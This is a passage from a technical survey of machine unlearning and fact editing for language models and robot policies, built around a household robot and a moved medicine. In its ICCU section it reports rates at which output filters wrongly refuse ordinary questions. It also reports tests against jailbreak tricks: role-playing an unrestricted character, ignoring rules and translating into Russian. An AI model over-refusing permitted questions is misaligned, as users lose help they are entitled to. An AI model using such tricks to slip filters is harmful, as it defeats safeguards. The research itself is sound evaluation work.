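| UniCLUN | Yes | Replay buffer, from 200 to 5,120 examples in the CIFAR-10 tests | The previous model and a random network | A class |
| UnCLe | No | No | A hypernetwork in use from the start, and the embeddings of all tasks | A task |
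| UG-CLU | Yes | Replay buffer | Nothing beyond the current model | One example |
| LwU | Yes | A retained sample, 10 percent by default | A copy of the model from before the deletion | One example, though single-example deletion failed on touch data |

LwU stores no old examples while it learns, but it needs retained data when a deletion request arrives. In the test that mixed learning and deletion, accuracy on the deleted class fell as the retained sample grew, from 62.9 percent with 1 percent of the data to 25.4 percent with 5 percent, 5.8 percent with 10 percent and zero with 25 percent. A robot that kept a tenth of its recordings for future deletion requests would in effect have a substantial replay buffer.

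For the kettle, the manufacturer can replace missing data with new recordings and then try UniCLUN, UG-CLU or LwU on the shared model. This would not work for someone who wants the robot to forget a medical treatment after the original recordings are gone, because new recordings would create more of the information they want deleted. If a robot is likely to receive such requests, its manufacturer needs to give it separate parts or a hypernetwork before it starts learning.

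## Replacing outdated facts or blocking them at the output

After the manufacturer deletes the medicine's old location, the resident still asks the robot for the medicine every evening. The robot can guess, fall back on an older belief or say that it doesn't know, but none of these gets the resident the medicine. An outdated fact therefore usually needs to be replaced with the current one.

### What a model answers after a deletion

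In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) measured what a language model answers after a fact is removed. They trained Llama-3 8B on passages with false claims about 50 famous people, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela, and then used three methods to unlearn the passages. The table covers questions that the original model answered correctly but got wrong after training on the false passages.

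| Method | Original answer returns | New wrong answer | False answer stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 21% | 66% | 12% |
| KL divergence (pushes outputs away from the earlier ones) | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 73% | 20% | 6% |

NPO also lowers the probability of the false text, but it pushes less as it succeeds. If $r$ is a word's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, the strength of the push is

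$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, this weight falls from 1 at the start to 0.18 once the probability is a tenth of what it was. Gradient ascent has no such weight to shrink its updates, which may be why it so often destroys the older answer too.

Getting the older answer back is ideal when the deleted claim was always false, but it can make things worse when the claim is outdated. If the resident kept the medicine in the bedroom before moving it to the bathroom, successfully deleting the bathroom location might send the robot to the bedroom. Recovery is also unreliable: facts that were well established in the original model, such as citizenship, usually came back, while causes of death mostly didn't.

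A model's guesses are hard to spot from its answers alone. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models confidently give wrong details about people who were not in their training data, though with less confidence than for people who were.

Sometimes the correct replacement for an outdated fact is a statement that the answer is unknown. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of a model that confidently repeats an invalidated scientific claim. The right update is to record the retraction, since there may be no new finding to replace the claim.

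### Swapping whole categories

*Knowledge Swapping via Learning and Unlearning* (Xing, Cheng and colleagues, ICML 2025) combines removal and learning in one task, in which a pretrained model must forget some categories, keep others and learn new ones. In one test, an image classifier with 100 categories had to forget five, keep 95 and learn five more from a separate collection of birds, pets, satellite images or plant leaves.

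The system freezes the original weights and trains small adapters in each block of the network. A penalty on the adapters' size limits how many blocks change. In the learning phase, the system minimises the loss on the retained and new categories. In the forgetting phase, it keeps both terms and adds a capped forget loss like the one Yang and colleagues used.

If a system forgets first to make room for new material, the later learning may stop the removal from working. Xing and colleagues tried both orders and tracked which layers changed. Learning mostly changed early layers, which detect simple features, while forgetting mostly changed late layers, which represent whole objects. Learning after forgetting therefore changes the features that the late layers receive.

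For example, suppose an early layer turns a picture of a lamp into the features $(1,0)$, and a late layer multiplies them by $(5,3)$ to get a lamp score of 5. Forgetting changes the late weights to $(0,3)$, so the score drops to 0. Later learning shifts the early layer, and the same picture now produces $(0.6,0.8)$. The score rises to 2.4 and the model recognises lamps again, although the later learning included no pictures of lamps.

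The results below are for the forgotten categories, so lower is better. Each range covers the different collections of new categories. Segmentation labels every pixel of an image, and detection finds and labels objects.

| Procedure | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 84.4 | 68.3 | 44.5 |
| Learn only | 82.0–82.8 | 60.7–65.5 | 37.5–37.6 |
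| Forget, then learn | 70.8–80.8 | 49.4–60.3 | 7.7–11.1 |
| Learn, then forget | 0 | 0.1–0.7 | 0.5–0.6 |

In classification, forgetting five categories before learning new ones worked little better than never forgetting them. When the model learned the new categories first, the forgetting step removed all five completely. Accuracy on the retained categories fell only from 88.1 percent to between 86.4 and 87.3 percent, and accuracy on the new ones was at least 91.7 percent.

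The comparison somewhat favours learning first, because the learning phase has no loss term that keeps the forgotten categories forgotten. A fairer test would use the forget loss in both phases. Learning first also solves the problem for only one update. When the researchers added another round of learning at the end, the segmentation score on the forgotten categories returned to between 45.5 and 57.3, so a robot that keeps learning also needs a way to protect earlier deletions. Still, it is sensible to train and check the successor before removing the old knowledge.

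A model that has forgotten a category also has to label those objects as something else. In the segmentation examples, the model labelled forgotten lamps as part of the wall, and a robot that did the same could knock a lamp over.

### Editing a single fact

Fact editing directly replaces one answer with another for a question such as "Where is the medicine?", whereas the new categories in these tests apply to different questions from the old ones. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes the most common approach, which treats certain layers of a language model as a lookup table. The subject of a question produces a list of numbers called a key, $k$. A weight matrix $W$ turns the key into a value, $v$, which leads the model to its answer. The editor searches for a value that produces the new answer, then changes $W$ so that it maps the old key to this value.

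The change $\Delta$ should also leave other facts alone, so the editor minimises

$$\lambda_1\lVert (W+\Delta)K-V\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert (W+\Delta)K_0-V_0\rVert^2.$$

$K$ and $V$ hold the keys and new values of the edited facts, and $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold those of the facts to preserve.

Suppose $W=(2,0)$. The plasters' key is $(1,0)$, and its dot product with $W$ gives a value of 2. The medicine's key is $(0.6,0.8)$, which gives 1.2, but the medicine's new location requires 3.2. Adding $(1.2,1.6)$ to $W$ achieves this but also raises the plasters' value from 2 to 3.2. Adding $(0,2.5)$ instead raises the medicine's value to 3.2 and leaves the plasters' value at 2. An editor called AlphaEdit allows only changes like the second, which leave the plasters' value unchanged. If both keys pointed in the same direction, no such change could update the medicine's value.

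Reported success rates depend heavily on the test. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that ROME, an early editor, succeeded on 95.5 percent of one set of edits under the usual evaluation but 58.5 percent under a more realistic one.

### What else changes when the medicine moves

A correct edit has consequences. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the tests in a benchmark called RippleEdits with the example of giving the musician Prince a new sibling. The answer to "What is the profession of Prince's sibling?" must change, and so must answers that use Prince's full name. The identity of Prince's mother must not. The same distinctions apply to the medicine:

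| Question | After the move |
|---|---|
| Where are my pills? | Changes to the kitchen drawer, whatever the wording |
| Which room should the robot go to for the evening dose? | Changes to the kitchen |
| What is in the bathroom cabinet? | The medicine comes off the list, but the plasters stay |
| Can a visiting child reach the medicine? | Unknown until someone checks the drawer |
| What is the dose, and when is it due? | Stays the same |
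| Where was the medicine last spring? | Stays the bathroom cabinet |
| Where do most people keep medicine? | Stays the same |

The third question is easy to miss because its subject is the cabinet, which has a different key. Editing the medicine's key may therefore leave the model listing medicine among the cabinet's contents. The question about the child's safety is even harder because the medicine's new location isn't enough to answer it.

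*ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to find dependent facts. If Alice's father changes to Carol, the system applies the rule that a mother is the father's spouse, looks up Carol's spouse, and edits Alice's father and mother together. For the medicine, the rule would be that an object is in the same room as its container. The system would look up the drawer's room and edit both facts at once.

Current editors handle these consequences badly. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editors on a six-billion-parameter model. On average, the edits changed 63 percent of the dependent facts that should have changed, but also 65 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same.

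Their own method sets the new values for related facts together. It limits changes to facts whose keys are close to those of facts worth preserving, and skips an edit if the planned values wouldn't produce the right answers. On Llama 3, it scored 72.4 and 63.8 on two preservation tests, while the best rival on each scored 58.7 and 49.7. It skipped about 4 percent of the edits. These are clear improvements, but far too many neighbouring facts still go wrong for anything as important as medicine.

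### After thousands of edits

A few edits do little harm. In *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), accuracy on the first edited fact fell only from 55.0 to 53.5 percent after four more edits. Longer sequences do much more damage. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that accuracy on medical facts fell to near zero after 50 to 100 edits made by training small adapters, while AlphaEdit still did moderately well at 100. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that performance dropped sharply by 50 edits in models that also process images, and that two methods collapsed at 250.

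Liu and colleagues tested sequences of 10,000 edits. On Llama 3, both AlphaEdit and an older editor, MEMIT, failed after 2,000 edits. The models had lost general language ability as well as the edited facts. Applying all 10,000 edits at once worked much better, so the problem comes from how the changes accumulate. If an editor ignores earlier edits, the limit on how much the weights can grow rises in proportion to the number of edits. The limit rises only logarithmically if the editor protects earlier edits, and it stays constant if all the edits are applied at once.

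They therefore designed a sequential editor that produces the same weights as making all the edits in one batch. It keeps a running sum over the keys of all edits so far and uses it to correct the weights at each step. After 10,000 edits with this method, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91.3 percent of them, and it scored 70.5 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 72.5 percent after the first 1,000. The weights match those from a batch exactly only if edits to one layer don't affect the others.

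A model can still score well on general tests after edits have changed many of its specific answers. On one benchmark in the same experiment, the model kept its original answers to unrelated questions only 11.3 percent of the time after 1,000 edits, and 8.8 percent after 10,000. On another, the figure stayed around 38 percent.

Batch equivalence also creates a problem for facts that change repeatedly. Suppose the medicine moves to the drawer and later to a shelf. Both edits have the same key and the batch objective includes both, so the best fit is roughly the average of their values, which may not correspond to any location. The editor should subtract the drawer edit from its sums before adding the shelf edit. It can do this if it has stored the drawer edit's key and value.

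Researchers disagree about why models collapse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, attribute the collapse to damage in the strongest directions of the weight matrices, and report that protecting these directions helps over up to 20,000 edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises directions in which the model's internal signals are so weak that even a small edit is relatively large.

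In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) collected about 506,000 questions from five months of changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. At one changed fact a week, a household would take almost five years to reach 250 edits, but a developer who updates a shared model for everyone would get there almost immediately.

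Storing the new facts outside the model worked far better. For each question, the system retrieved the two most similar stored entries and gave them to the model. Accuracy was almost perfect on the original questions and 79 percent on rephrased ones, and answering took at most twice as long. But questions that combined two updated facts hardly improved, because the system retrieved both facts only 10 percent of the time. A robot with this memory might retrieve the fact that the medicine is in the drawer but not the fact that the drawer is in a different room, and so go to the wrong room.

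### Recognising a question and withholding the answer

Blocking leaves the weights alone and stops the answer from getting out. Bae, Lee and Yang (2026), in *CURaTE*, train a separate model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning end up close together. They start from ordinary questions and have a language model write a paraphrase of each, along with questions that look similar but mean something else. For a pair of questions at distance $d$, the training loss is

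$$\tfrac12\big[y\,d^2+(1-y)\max(0,m-d)^2\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 for paraphrases and 0 for lookalikes. Training therefore pulls paraphrases together and pushes lookalikes apart until they are at least $m$ away from each other.

All this happens before deployment and needs no forget set. When a removal request arrives, the system only stores the numbers that represent it. It compares each new question with every stored request and refuses to answer if the closest match's similarity reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7 and the stored request is "Where is the medicine?", the system refuses a question about pills with a similarity of 0.85 but normally answers one about plasters with a similarity of 0.5.

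In a test with requests from 30 people in ten rounds, the system processed each round in 0.04 seconds and added 0.01 seconds to each question. Most rival methods took between 179 and 328 seconds a round.

A second test, TOFU, uses invented authors, so the model can know about them only from the researchers' own training. Scores measure how closely answers match the correct ones. These are the results after the third round of removals:

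| Method | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.509 | 0.973 | 0.913 |
| CURaTE | 0.043 | 0.961 | 0.913 |
| NPO | 0.065 | 0.815 | 0.895 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

Training on lookalike questions made the detector's refusals much more accurate. When random unrelated questions were used instead, the detector caught nearly everything it should, but only 58 percent of its refusals were justified. With the lookalikes, 90 percent were justified, and it caught 93 percent of the questions it should have blocked. Missing the other 7 percent may be tolerable for a medicine's old location but not for a dangerous recipe. Bae and colleagues caution that they have not fully tested deliberate attacks, or the thousands or millions of requests a real service might receive.

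*ICCU* adds a second check. It groups the examples in a removal request by topic and has a language model write one refusal rule for each group, such as a rule against explaining how to make hazardous chemical agents. It then discards the examples and keeps the rules and the centre of each group. If a new question is far from every centre, the model answers normally. Otherwise, a language model checks whether any of the rules for the nearest groups applies.

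With Llama-3-8B, the method refused 97 percent of questions about hazardous biology, 97 percent about cyberattacks and 93 percent about hazardous chemistry. It wrongly refused 3.1 percent of general knowledge questions. That rate rose to 5.0 percent without the rule check and 27.4 percent without the distance check. Simply asking a language model whether each question was about a forbidden topic caught 33 to 64 percent of the hazardous questions.

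It also withstood two common tricks: telling the model to play an unrestricted character and telling it to ignore its rules. When questions were translated into Russian, a trained classifier's refusal rate fell to between 11 and 20 percent, while ICCU still refused at least 94 percent. However, ICCU also produced more wrong refusals, up to 12 percent in one test. To undo a removal, the operator only has to delete the rules.

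### Blocking compared with erasing

Bae and colleagues argue that unlearning should mean preventing a model from outputting flagged information, even if the model still contains it. As with any output block, someone who copies the weights can bypass the filter. *ICCU* acknowledges that the knowledge remains, but argues that methods that change the weights often only suppress it too.

Good evidence supports that reply. In the *RESTOR* experiments, the model had seen each false claim about 60 times, yet NPO restored most of the original answers without any text that contained them. The original knowledge had evidently survived being overwritten. In the CURaTE experiments, O3, a method that trains an adapter to unlearn, reduced accuracy on forgotten science questions to between 5 and 21 percent, but it was much worse at withholding the answers when the researchers reworded the questions.

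This weakens the case for changing weights, but a weight change still makes the knowledge harder to recover, whereas a filter gives no protection once someone bypasses it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) points out that related facts can give away a deleted one. This also applies to blocked facts.

For private facts, a readable list of refusal rules can itself be a leak, just as a disabled skill can.

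Replacing an outdated fact is clearly better than blocking it. The new fact is best kept in an outside record, such as the robot's map, where the owner can read it and change it again. Editing the weights is worthwhile only if the model keeps giving the old answer despite the record. A block is useful while nobody knows the new location, since saying "I don't know" is better than sending the resident to an empty cabinet.

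For a dangerous fact, the manufacturer should start with an output filter, because it works within seconds. Sometimes the fact can then be made harmless. For example, if the robot has been telling visitors the door code, the owner can change the code so that the old one no longer works. Instructions for making a poison can't be made harmless this way. If outsiders can get the model's weights, the manufacturer should also try to remove such instructions from the weights, even if this damages some other knowledge, and keep the filter on in case the removal was incomplete.

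## Removing a behaviour from a robot's control policy

To remove a robot's habit of hurrying, the manufacturer has to change how the robot moves and leave it able to finish its trip. A language model can refuse to give out a door code without doing anything else, but a robot halfway across a kitchen with a full kettle can't just refuse to move, because it still has to hold the kettle level and put it down somewhere.

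### Why policies are harder to edit than classifiers

Unlike an image classifier's answer, a robot policy's action changes the next image it receives, so an edit can lead the robot into situations that appear in neither the forget set nor the retain set. For example, if the edited robot holds a kettle at a new angle, the kettle hides a different part of the table, and the next action depends on that unfamiliar image.

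Small errors also add up over many actions. Suppose a robot takes 200 actions per trip, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a mistake that the robot can't recover from. The robot then completes about 82 percent of its trips. If unlearning raises that chance to 0.5 percent, it completes only about 37 percent. A classifier whose error rate rose by the same amount would still be right 99.5 percent of the time. Real policies may do better, since later actions can correct some earlier mistakes, but unlearning may also weaken those corrections because they come from the same edited weights.

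In a vision-language-action model, a habit can depend at once on vision, the link between images and words, and action preferences. If the manufacturer edits only one of these parts, the others may still produce the habit.

### Editing vision, language and action in turn

Ranjan and Polyzou designed VLA-Forget to edit all three parts. They tested it mainly on OpenVLA-7B, an openly available policy with seven billion weights that outputs movements as tokens, much as a language model outputs words. Given the forget, retain and boundary sets, the method works in three stages:

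1. **Vision:** it edits layers of the image encoder so that the sight of the target no longer triggers the behaviour.
2. **Link to language:** it edits the projector, which converts image features into a form the language model can use, to break the association between the object and the unwanted response.
3. **Action:** it edits upper layers of the language model, which turn the image and instruction into movements.

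All the edits go into small adapters, so the developer can undo them by taking the adapters out.

VLA-Forget changes only a few layers in each part. In the first two stages, it gives each layer $l$ the score

$$\frac{\lVert g_f\rVert}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert}\,\big(1-\cos(g_f,g_r)\big),$$

where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the layer's gradients for the forget loss and the retain loss, and $\theta_l$ stands for its weights. The fraction is large when the layer matters a lot to the unwanted behaviour. The bracket is small when raising the forget loss would also raise the retain loss. If the fraction is 0.02 in two layers, and the cosines are 0.9 and −0.5, the scores are 0.002 and 0.03, so the method would edit the second layer first.

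The score for the action layers is the size of the forget gradient divided by the size of the retain gradient. The method starts with three or four high-scoring layers and adds another only if the behaviour persists.

Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{retain}}+a\,L_{\text{features}}-b\,L_{\text{forget}}-c\,L_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

$L_{\text{retain}}$ grows when the policy stops reproducing the actions it should keep. $L_{\text{features}}$ grows when the internal image features for retain and boundary examples change. $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the ordinary loss on the forget set, so subtracting it amounts to gradient ascent. $L_{\text{mismatch}}$ measures how far the outputs on the forget set have moved from the original outputs, and subtracting it pushes them further away. When the gradients of these terms conflict, the method removes the conflicting parts, much as LwU does with its projection.

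The subtracted terms have no upper limit, so the method depends on stopping training in time. When Ranjan and Polyzou switched off early stopping, task success fell from 78 to 66 percent. The objective also contains no example of what the robot should do instead, so it can make carrying the kettle fast and tilted less likely, but it doesn't specifically favour carrying it slowly and upright over dropping it.

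### VLA-Forget's results

These are the results for OpenVLA-7B on Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of recordings from real robots:

| Method | Forgetting score (recordings) | Accuracy lost on kept behaviour (recordings) | Task success (acting) | Safety violations (acting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78 | 28 points | 68% | 17% |
| SalUn | 89 | 26 points | 71% | 12% |
| NPO | 90 | 23 points | 74% | 8% |
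| Gradient ascent | 93 | 45 points | 40% | 5% |
| VLA-Forget | 93 | 21 points | 78% | 5% |

VLA-Forget and gradient ascent had the same forgetting score and rate of safety violations, but the policy edited by gradient ascent completed only about half as many tasks as the one edited by VLA-Forget. A developer who checked only the forget set would rate the two methods equally. Results were similar for π0-FAST, another policy, where task success was 75 percent with VLA-Forget and 38 percent with gradient ascent.

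The forgetting score and the accuracy come from recorded trajectories. The policy receives a recorded image and instruction, and the test compares its predicted action tokens with the recorded ones. Ranjan and Polyzou define the forgetting score as a loss, so a score of 93 must be a rescaled value, not the percentage of the behaviour removed.

The paper defines task success and safety violations as outcomes of runs in which the policy acts. But Open X-Embodiment consists of recordings, which can't show what a new action would have caused, and the paper doesn't explain how the policy acted in it. Ranjan and Polyzou list real-robot testing as future work, so the 78 percent figure is not evidence about how a physical arm would behave after the edit.

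The comparison also omits the original policy's success rate, so it is hard to judge how much unlearning harms performance. The 21-point loss of accuracy on kept behaviour suggests that the harm is considerable even with the best method.

Editing the vision stage along with the other two parts helped less than the design suggests. Without the vision edit, task success was 77 percent and the violation rate 6 percent, against 78 and 5 for the full method. Those differences are within the usual variation between runs. Editing vision alone was much worse, with 65 percent success and 12 percent violations. For this set of behaviours, most of the benefit seems to come from editing the action layers and the link to language. Editing vision might matter more for the kettle if the robot can't tell a full one from an empty one.

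Higher learning rates made the robot safer but less useful. The lowest rate gave 80 percent success and 11 percent violations, and the highest gave 62 percent success and 3 percent violations. No setting eliminated violations, so a manufacturer would still need a separate limit on the robot's speed with hot liquids.

### Showing the policy what to do instead

Li and colleagues tested another kind of edit, called redirect, on a physical arm running the policy that had learned to release a cup at the wrong point. At the moments where the bad demonstrations depart from the good ones, redirect trains the policy toward the actions people took in similar situations in the good demonstrations. The edited policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, while a policy retrained without the bad demonstrations succeeded in all 20.

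They also compared each edited policy's actions with the retrained policy's in the same recorded situations. The redirect edit closed only about 25 percent of the gap at the critical moments, yet it restored nearly all the lost success. Gradient ascent moved the actions further from the retrained policy's, and the strongest version nearly tripled the gap. Making an action less likely evidently doesn't make the policy act as it would have without the bad demonstrations.

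The reverse happened in a different type of policy, where one edit changed the loss on the removed demonstrations by 32 times the amount needed to match retraining, but the actions didn't change. Measures from recordings can therefore miss a successful repair or indicate a removal that has no effect on the robot.

For the kettle, the redirect edit is more promising than pure ascent because the manufacturer can easily record slow, upright trips. It is less suitable for privacy requests because Li and colleagues could still detect that the repaired policy had trained on the bad demonstrations.

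### Suppressing the features behind a recurring failure

A robot arm sometimes closes its gripper on empty air, moves across the table and opens the gripper over a plate. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call this state hallucination, because the policy keeps acting as if the robot had reached a state it never reached. Their method, SOUL, starts from the robot's own runs and doesn't require identifying the demonstrations that caused the problem.

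The first step is to label each run by its outcome. A run is a clean success if it completes the task without hallucination, and a hallucination failure if it fails and contains at least one hallucination. The remaining failures have other causes, such as an object slipping out of the gripper.

Next, SOUL trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the policy's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. This autoencoder has 4,096 features, at most 100 of which are active for each image patch. SOUL averages each feature over regions such as the gripper or the target object, takes the peak of that average during each run, and then averages the peaks over the runs in each group.

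Let $h$ be a feature's average in hallucination failures, $n$ its average in other failures and $s$ its average in clean successes. The paper builds its forgetting score from several parts, which add up to

$$2.5\,h-n-1.5\,s.$$

A feature with $h=0.9$, $n=0.3$ and $s=0.1$ scores 1.8. One active in every kind of failure, with $n=0.8$, scores only 1.3. Subtracting $n$ helps SOUL find features specific to hallucination.

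Finally, SOUL picks the five combinations of region and feature with the highest scores, along with five that accompany success. It trains adapters on the policy to minimise

$$\text{average of } z_{\text{forget}}^2-\lambda\times\text{average of } z_{\text{success}},$$

where $z$ is a feature's activity. It measures the first average on hallucination failures and the second on clean successes. The autoencoder stays fixed during this training, and the robot doesn't need it afterwards.

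Lee and colleagues tested SOUL on pick-and-place tasks with OpenVLA and π0.5, a successor to π0. These are the simulation results:

| Version | OpenVLA: runs with hallucination | OpenVLA: task success | π0.5: runs with hallucination | π0.5: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 70% | 26% | 40% | 42% |
| Gradient ascent | 84% | 0% | 60% | 5% |
| SOUL | 44% | 58% | 23% | 54% |

Across all experiments, including some on a physical Franka arm, hallucinations fell by 21.7 points on average and task success rose by 22.1 points. In the physical tests, which had 50 runs across both policies, clean success rose by an average of 20 points. This is good evidence that the method can work outside simulation, though the tests covered only a few simple tasks.

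Gradient ascent made hallucinations more common overall but eliminated one type, in which the robot opens an empty gripper at the destination, presumably because the robot rarely got that far. A test that counted only this type would have given the policy a perfect score even though gradient ascent had ruined it.

### What losing 11 percent means

SOUL preserved 89 percent of what had worked before, averaged over tasks that had succeeded and individual steps, such as grasps, that had been free of hallucination. It also turned 40 percent of the failed tasks into successes.

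In simulation, the original policies succeeded in about 34 of every 100 runs. Losing 11 percent of those successes removes about four, and correcting 40 percent of the 66 failures adds about 26. The total is about 56 successes, which matches the reported average.

The same rates would harm a robot that already works well. If it succeeds 95 times out of 100, it loses about ten successes and gains two. If $p$ is the original success rate, the edit breaks even when

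$$0.11\,p=0.40\,(1-p),$$

which gives a $p$ of about 78 percent. The rates would probably differ for a better policy, but a manufacturer shouldn't assume that SOUL would improve a robot that seldom fails.

Some of the 11 percent may be ordinary variation, because an unchanged policy would also fail at some tasks on a second attempt. The number is also uncertain because the simulations seem to include only about 57 original successes, and 11 percent of them is about six runs.

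The preservation figure is an average, so it doesn't show which successes were lost, which matters more than how many. It covers only the pick-and-place tasks in the experiments, and SOUL's objective protects only the success features that SOUL selected. A manufacturer would need to test the evacuation routine separately, even if the edit has nothing to do with doors.

SOUL might help with the kettle if the robot rushes because it treats a full kettle as empty. The manufacturer would label each run as a safe trip, a rushed trip with a full kettle, or an unrelated failure. But if the robot tends to rush whatever it is carrying, the features behind the rushing may also be active when it carries laundry, and suppressing them could slow down everything it does.

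### Removing experience from reinforcement learning

The policies above learned by copying people. In reinforcement learning, a policy improves through rewards for the results of its actions. Many such systems learn a value function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Deleting an experience from these systems means changing which actions have high expected rewards.

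*Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods for removing what a policy has learned about one training environment, such as the layout of a home. The first lowers the value function in that environment while holding it steady elsewhere. The second repeatedly alters a copy of the environment, for instance by adding false obstacles, and trains the policy in the altered version. In a simple grid world, the first method raised the average number of steps needed to reach a goal in the removed environment from 19.3 to 55.8 and changed it little in most other environments.

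A policy retrained without that environment performed almost as well there as before, because it could apply general skills learned in the other environments. Ye and colleagues therefore reject retraining as the standard and define forgetting as performing badly in the removed environment. This definition makes some sense for privacy, since an observer could reconstruct 50 percent of the grid from the policy's behaviour before the removal and only 20 percent afterwards. But unusually poor performance can itself reveal the removal, as with the medical treatment.

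Defining unlearning as minimising reward is dangerous. In a simulated aircraft-landing task, collisions tripled after unlearning. A household robot trained to earn as little reward as possible near a full kettle could do so by pouring boiling water on the floor.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TrajDeleter*, remove individual trajectories, which are recorded sequences of situations, actions and rewards. Their method first trains the policy to maximise

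$$\text{average } Q \text{ on kept data}-\lambda\times\text{average } Q \text{ on data to forget}.$$

It then trains for a shorter period to bring the value function on the kept data back toward the original, because the first phase can make the policy unstable. Skipping this second phase cut the average return by about 1,300 points on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward as fast as possible.

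One of their experiments resembles the removal of bad demonstrations. Gong and colleagues corrupted some of Hopper's training trajectories by replacing the actions with 1.5 times their average value. They trained policies on the corrupted data and used TrajDeleter to remove the bad trajectories. They then compared the average return with that of policies trained only on clean data:

| Share of data corrupted | Trained on clean data | Trained on corrupted data | After removal |
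|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,357 | 2,169 | 3,299 |
| 5% | 3,357 | 2,059 | 3,421 |

Corrupting 1 percent of the data reduced the return by 35 percent, and removal brought it back to within 2 percent of the clean level. In the paper's main tests on Hopper, a removal took 3.4 minutes, compared with 200 minutes for retraining. However, the researchers knew exactly which trajectories were bad, while a manufacturer investigating a spill would first have to find them. The method also needs the remaining training data, which a system that keeps learning may no longer have.

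Unlearning can also use a much gentler penalty. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) studies language-model agents that attempt each task several times and learn from how each attempt compares with the group. Suppose four attempts each earn a reward of 10, and the system adds the trajectory to be forgotten, with a reward of 9.9. The standard calculation scores the four good attempts at +0.5 each and the unwanted one at −2.0, although the rewards hardly differ. The paper's method excludes the unwanted trajectory from the group's statistics, so the scores become 0 and −0.1. This makes the agent slightly less likely to repeat the unwanted trajectory, without a false update from the good attempts.

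Exact removal is possible in very small problems. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) proves that a system can delete one user's episode and end up with the same distribution of policies as if a neutral episode had taken its place. The learner adds noise to its running counts of what happened, so that changing one episode often leaves the policy as it was. On average, deletion takes a fraction $\rho\sqrt{\ln T}$ of the computation needed for retraining, where $T$ is the number of episodes. With 10,000 episodes and $\rho=0.1$, that is about 30 percent. A smaller $\rho$ reduces the computation but requires more noise, which slows learning.

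The proof covers problems with a finite list of situations and actions, where the system can keep a count for each combination. A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so the method doesn't apply to it directly.

### Repeated removal on one physical robot

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study in which one physical robot goes through many rounds of learning and removal. The closest experiments each leave out part of the problem:

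| Work | Tested on | Rounds of removal | Learning between removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues | Image classifiers | Several, within up to 30 requests | New tasks |
| Gong and colleagues | Simulated walking robots | Up to ten | The same trajectories again |
| Ranjan and Polyzou | Recordings and benchmark tasks | One | None |
| Li and colleagues | Simulation and a physical arm | One | None |
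| Lee and colleagues | Simulation and a physical arm | One | None |

In simulation, Gong and colleagues taught policies a set of trajectories and then removed it ten times, and the average return stayed within 4 percent of the original. This is somewhat reassuring, but each round restored the same knowledge through a million training steps, which could repair damage from the previous removal. A household robot would instead learn different chores between removals, usually from a few demonstrations.

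Ranjan and Polyzou warn that repeated edits could gradually degrade a robot's actions or its grasp of instructions. If each removal eliminated 11 percent of the remaining successes and later training restored none of them, only 56 percent of the original successes would be left after five removals.

Such an experiment would be laborious but feasible. A laboratory could give one robot arm ten skills and a sequence of 20 learning and removal requests, and test every skill 20 times after each request. At Li and colleagues' limit of 25 seconds a trial, the 4,000 trials would take about 28 hours of robot time, plus the time to reset the objects. The sequence should include at least one skill that the robot never practises between tests, such as unlocking a door.

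## Why removed knowledge comes back and how to prevent it

Adhikari and colleagues had image classifiers learn and remove knowledge in a mixed sequence, and the removed knowledge partly came back. They split the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet into 20 tasks of ten classes each and followed one task, Task 0, through a random series of requests. They tested six existing unlearning methods, each combined with the replay method DER++. When the system removed a task, it also deleted that task's examples from the replay buffer.

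### One task through a long sequence

The network learned Task 3 and then Task 0. Removing Task 3 sharply lowered accuracy on Task 0 with all six methods. Learning Task 9 recovered some of that accuracy, because the buffer still held examples of Task 0. Accuracy on Task 0 then stayed fairly steady until the system removed Tasks 17 and 7 in a row, which lowered it again.

By the time the request to remove Task 0 arrived, three of the methods, including SSD and SCRUB, had already reduced accuracy on Task 0 to random guessing. A method that imitates a random teacher lowered it partway, then to random guessing only at the next removal. SalUn and JiT, which smooths the model's outputs, had almost no effect on it.

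The sequence ended with several new tasks. During these, accuracy on Task 0 rose again even though the buffer no longer held any of its examples. This happened with every method except SCRUB, whose network seemed to have collapsed midway. The rise counts as a relapse for all of these methods except SalUn and JiT, which had barely removed the knowledge in the first place.

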